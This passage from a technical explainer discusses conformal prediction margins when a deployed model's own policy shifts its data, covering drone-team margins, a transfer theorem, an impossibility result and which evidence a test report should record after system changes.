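The team therefore suggests estimating both constants from the largest changes observed across a grid of radii. If the estimates are valid upper bounds with confidence 1 − δ_β, the overall confidence falls to 1 − δ − δ_β. The agent may still react more strongly to a plan the team has not tried.

When the equations of motion are known, a tighter calculation is possible. Cherenson and Panagou study teams of robots in which each class of robot has its own margin and a change in any margin can affect every robot. One of their simulations has three light and three heavy drones carrying a load together. The margin covers the gap between the force the controller requests and the force the drone produces. Each class must satisfy

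r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c‖r_new − r_old‖,

where r_c is the new margin for class c and the last factor is the change in the whole list of margins. They derived κ = 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. In simulated pairs of missions with identical random events, the measured sensitivities never exceeded these values. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins were 0.159 and 1.481 newtons, and they covered 99.9% and 96.1% of missions against a target of 90%.

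This calculation required limits on every unknown force, so it would be hard to repeat for pedestrians. The score's design is easier to reuse. A whole mission counts as one data point per class, however strongly the robots affect one another, and the engineers choose how many robots may exceed the margin before the mission counts as a miss. If no set of margins satisfies all the conditions, the team returns to the starting margins.

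*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes another approach, building on methods that give more weight to calibration data typical of the new policy. These weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, and no weighting helps if the old policy never produced the situations that the new one will.

### Coverage at the stable point

Every update needs new calibration runs or a correction. Once retraining reaches a stable point, one calibration stays valid until something else changes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study how much coverage engineers can guarantee when retraining has come close to the stable model but not reached it.

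They measure shifts in the data by **total variation**, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The earth mover's distance would not be suitable. If every error moves from just inside the margin to just outside it, the earth mover's distance is tiny but coverage drops from 100% to zero. Their sensitivity L is a number such that, for any two predictors f and g,

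TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L·d(f, g),

where d is some chosen distance between predictors.

Suppose a team has a predictor f at a distance e from the stable one, and calibrates it on fresh data from its own deployment. The transfer theorem states that f's prediction sets cover at least

1 − α − L·e

of the outcomes on the data that the stable predictor produces. The proof takes two steps. Ordinary conformal prediction gives coverage of 1 − α on f's own data. Whether a set covers the outcome is an event, so its probability changes by at most the total variation between the two distributions, which is at most L·e. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and e = 0.1, coverage is at least 85%.

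If the team deploys f and stops retraining, this loss does not occur, because the data still come from f's own deployment. The theorem matters when the fleet switches to the stable model but some part of the system still uses the earlier prediction sets.

### The impossibility result and the cost in data

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that for L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and useful prediction sets for every system. Their proof uses a yes-or-no outcome and a model that predicts its probability. In one system, the true probability is slightly above the prediction, so repeated retraining raises both until they are close to 1. In the other, it is slightly below, so retraining lowers both until they are close to 0. If the gap between the true probability and the prediction is about 1/n, a total of n examples is too few to tell the systems apart. The only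 prediction set that is safe in both systems contains both "yes" and "no", so it gives no information about the outcome.

This limits how well engineers can predict where retraining will end, but they can still test the model they have deployed. If they deploy a prediction of 1 in either system and leave it there, the outcome is almost always "yes", so a prediction set containing only "yes" is valid and useful. Engineers who calibrate each release on its own data do not need to know where retraining will end.

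For L below 1, coverage at the stable point is possible but takes more data. Suppose the outcome has probability a + Lθ when the model predicts θ. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so an error of δ in estimating a becomes δ/(1 − L) at the stable point. To compensate, engineers must estimate a more precisely by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. In simulations with L up to 0.7, the data needed to come within 2 percentage points of the target grew roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)².

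These figures are for the worst case, in which the outcome reinforces the prediction. If the outcome moves against the prediction with the same strength, the error at the stable point is δ/(1 + L), which is smaller than without feedback.

### How the threshold depends on the chosen distance

The sensitivity L is defined only relative to a chosen distance d. In an example from the paper, a bank lends to applicants whose score is above a threshold, and L equals the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants near the threshold. If the bank reports scores from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, this density becomes 1,000 times smaller, so L = 2 becomes L = 0.002 even though the bank and its customers have not changed.

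In the impossibility proof, d is the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities, so L bounds how much the true probability changes per unit change in the prediction. This makes L = 1 a natural threshold. The paper extends the proof to other inputs and outcomes but not to other distances. If d is measured between the weights of a neural network, L = 1 has no special significance.

The paper's claim that L below 1 is enough for retraining to converge on a finite set of models therefore seems too strong. In the earlier example of graded braking, retraining turned a prediction θ into 1 − θ, so it alternated between 0 and 1 if it started at either. With the absolute difference as the distance, L is 1. Doubling this distance gives L = 0.5, but retraining still alternates. The condition for the paper's other method, that Lβ/γ is below 1, has the same problem. Here β and γ both describe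 how sharply the average loss curves with the parameters, so their ratio does not depend on the parameters' units, but L does. With squared loss β equals γ, so doubling the distance reduces Lβ/γ from 1 to 0.5. The contraction factor of Perdomo and colleagues avoids this problem because its β measures how the gradient responds to a change in the data, so the units cancel. The loss of coverage in the transfer theorem, L·e, does not depend on the units either, since doubling every distance halves L and doubles e.

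### What the guarantees leave out

A coverage of 90% is an average over runs. If one run in ten takes place in rain, a margin could reach 90% by covering every dry run and no wet ones. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a partial remedy. Its method provides coverage under each shift in the inputs that engineers list, so they still have to think of rain beforehand.

Coverage also does not limit how far the error can exceed the margin. A team that cares about severity could instead control an average loss, as *Performative Risk Control* (2025) does for models that change their own data, but a bound on the average still allows rare disasters.

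A 10% miss rate would be far too high for collisions, and lower rates need many more runs. For a miss rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the binomial calculation needs about 3,000 independent runs per episode, and the simpler formula needs about 1.5 million. The confidence also applies to each episode separately, so with δ = 0.05, the guaranteed chance that 20 successive radii all reach their target coverage is only about 36%.

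The starting policy must already be safe. In principle engineers can ensure this by choosing a very large first radius, but the planner may then find no path in a narrow street. The starting margins that Cherenson and Panagou keep as a fallback must also remain safe in every later round, so engineers would have to check them again if the surroundings changed.

These corrections cover only the shift that the robot's own plan causes. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantees for planning hold only if the deployment environment matches the training environment. A new city or a hard winter can break the guarantee even when the plan stays the same.

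### What a test report should state

A measured error rate belongs to the whole system that produced the test runs, so the module's version number is not enough to identify what the team tested. The report should also give:

- **The controller version**, including the planner, its gains, the safety margin and how often it replans.
- **The deployed partners**, meaning the exact versions of the other learned modules in the machine and, if they affect the traffic, the models running in other vehicles.
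- **The data-collection policy**, meaning which model drove during the test, where and when it drove, which runs the team kept, and whether it used any of them for training.
- **The statistical claim**, with the number of independent runs, the target coverage, the confidence and the source of any sensitivity constants.

The partner modules matter even if they did well in their own tests, because two modules can compensate for each other's errors, as in the earlier example of mismatched releases.

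| Change after the test | Effect on the evidence | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| New module weights | The recorded scores describe the old module | Rescore held-out runs with the new module and add the bound for the change of plan |
| New planner, gains or margin | The machine will visit different states | Add a proven bound on the shift, or collect new runs |
| New partner module | The same as for a new controller | Collect new runs with the exact combination |
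| New rule for saving runs | New scores are not comparable with the old ones | Save every run, or a random sample |
| New city, season or sensor | Bounds on the effect of the plan do not apply | Collect new runs under the new conditions |

Evidence collected before a change can still support a guarantee afterward. By the argument behind the transfer theorem, if the module and margin stay the same, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions. If coverage was 95% and the distance is at most 0.03, coverage is still at least 92%. Coverage depends only on how often the score exceeds the margin, so engineers can compare the distributions of scores instead of images.

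If no bound is available, a short supervised test can check the new combination directly. Suppose the team fixes the margin in advance and 29 independent runs all stay inside it. If the true coverage were below 90%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. To show 99% coverage with the same confidence, the team would need 299 runs without a miss. These runs need a safety driver or a low speed limit, because the team does not yet know whether the margin is wide enough.
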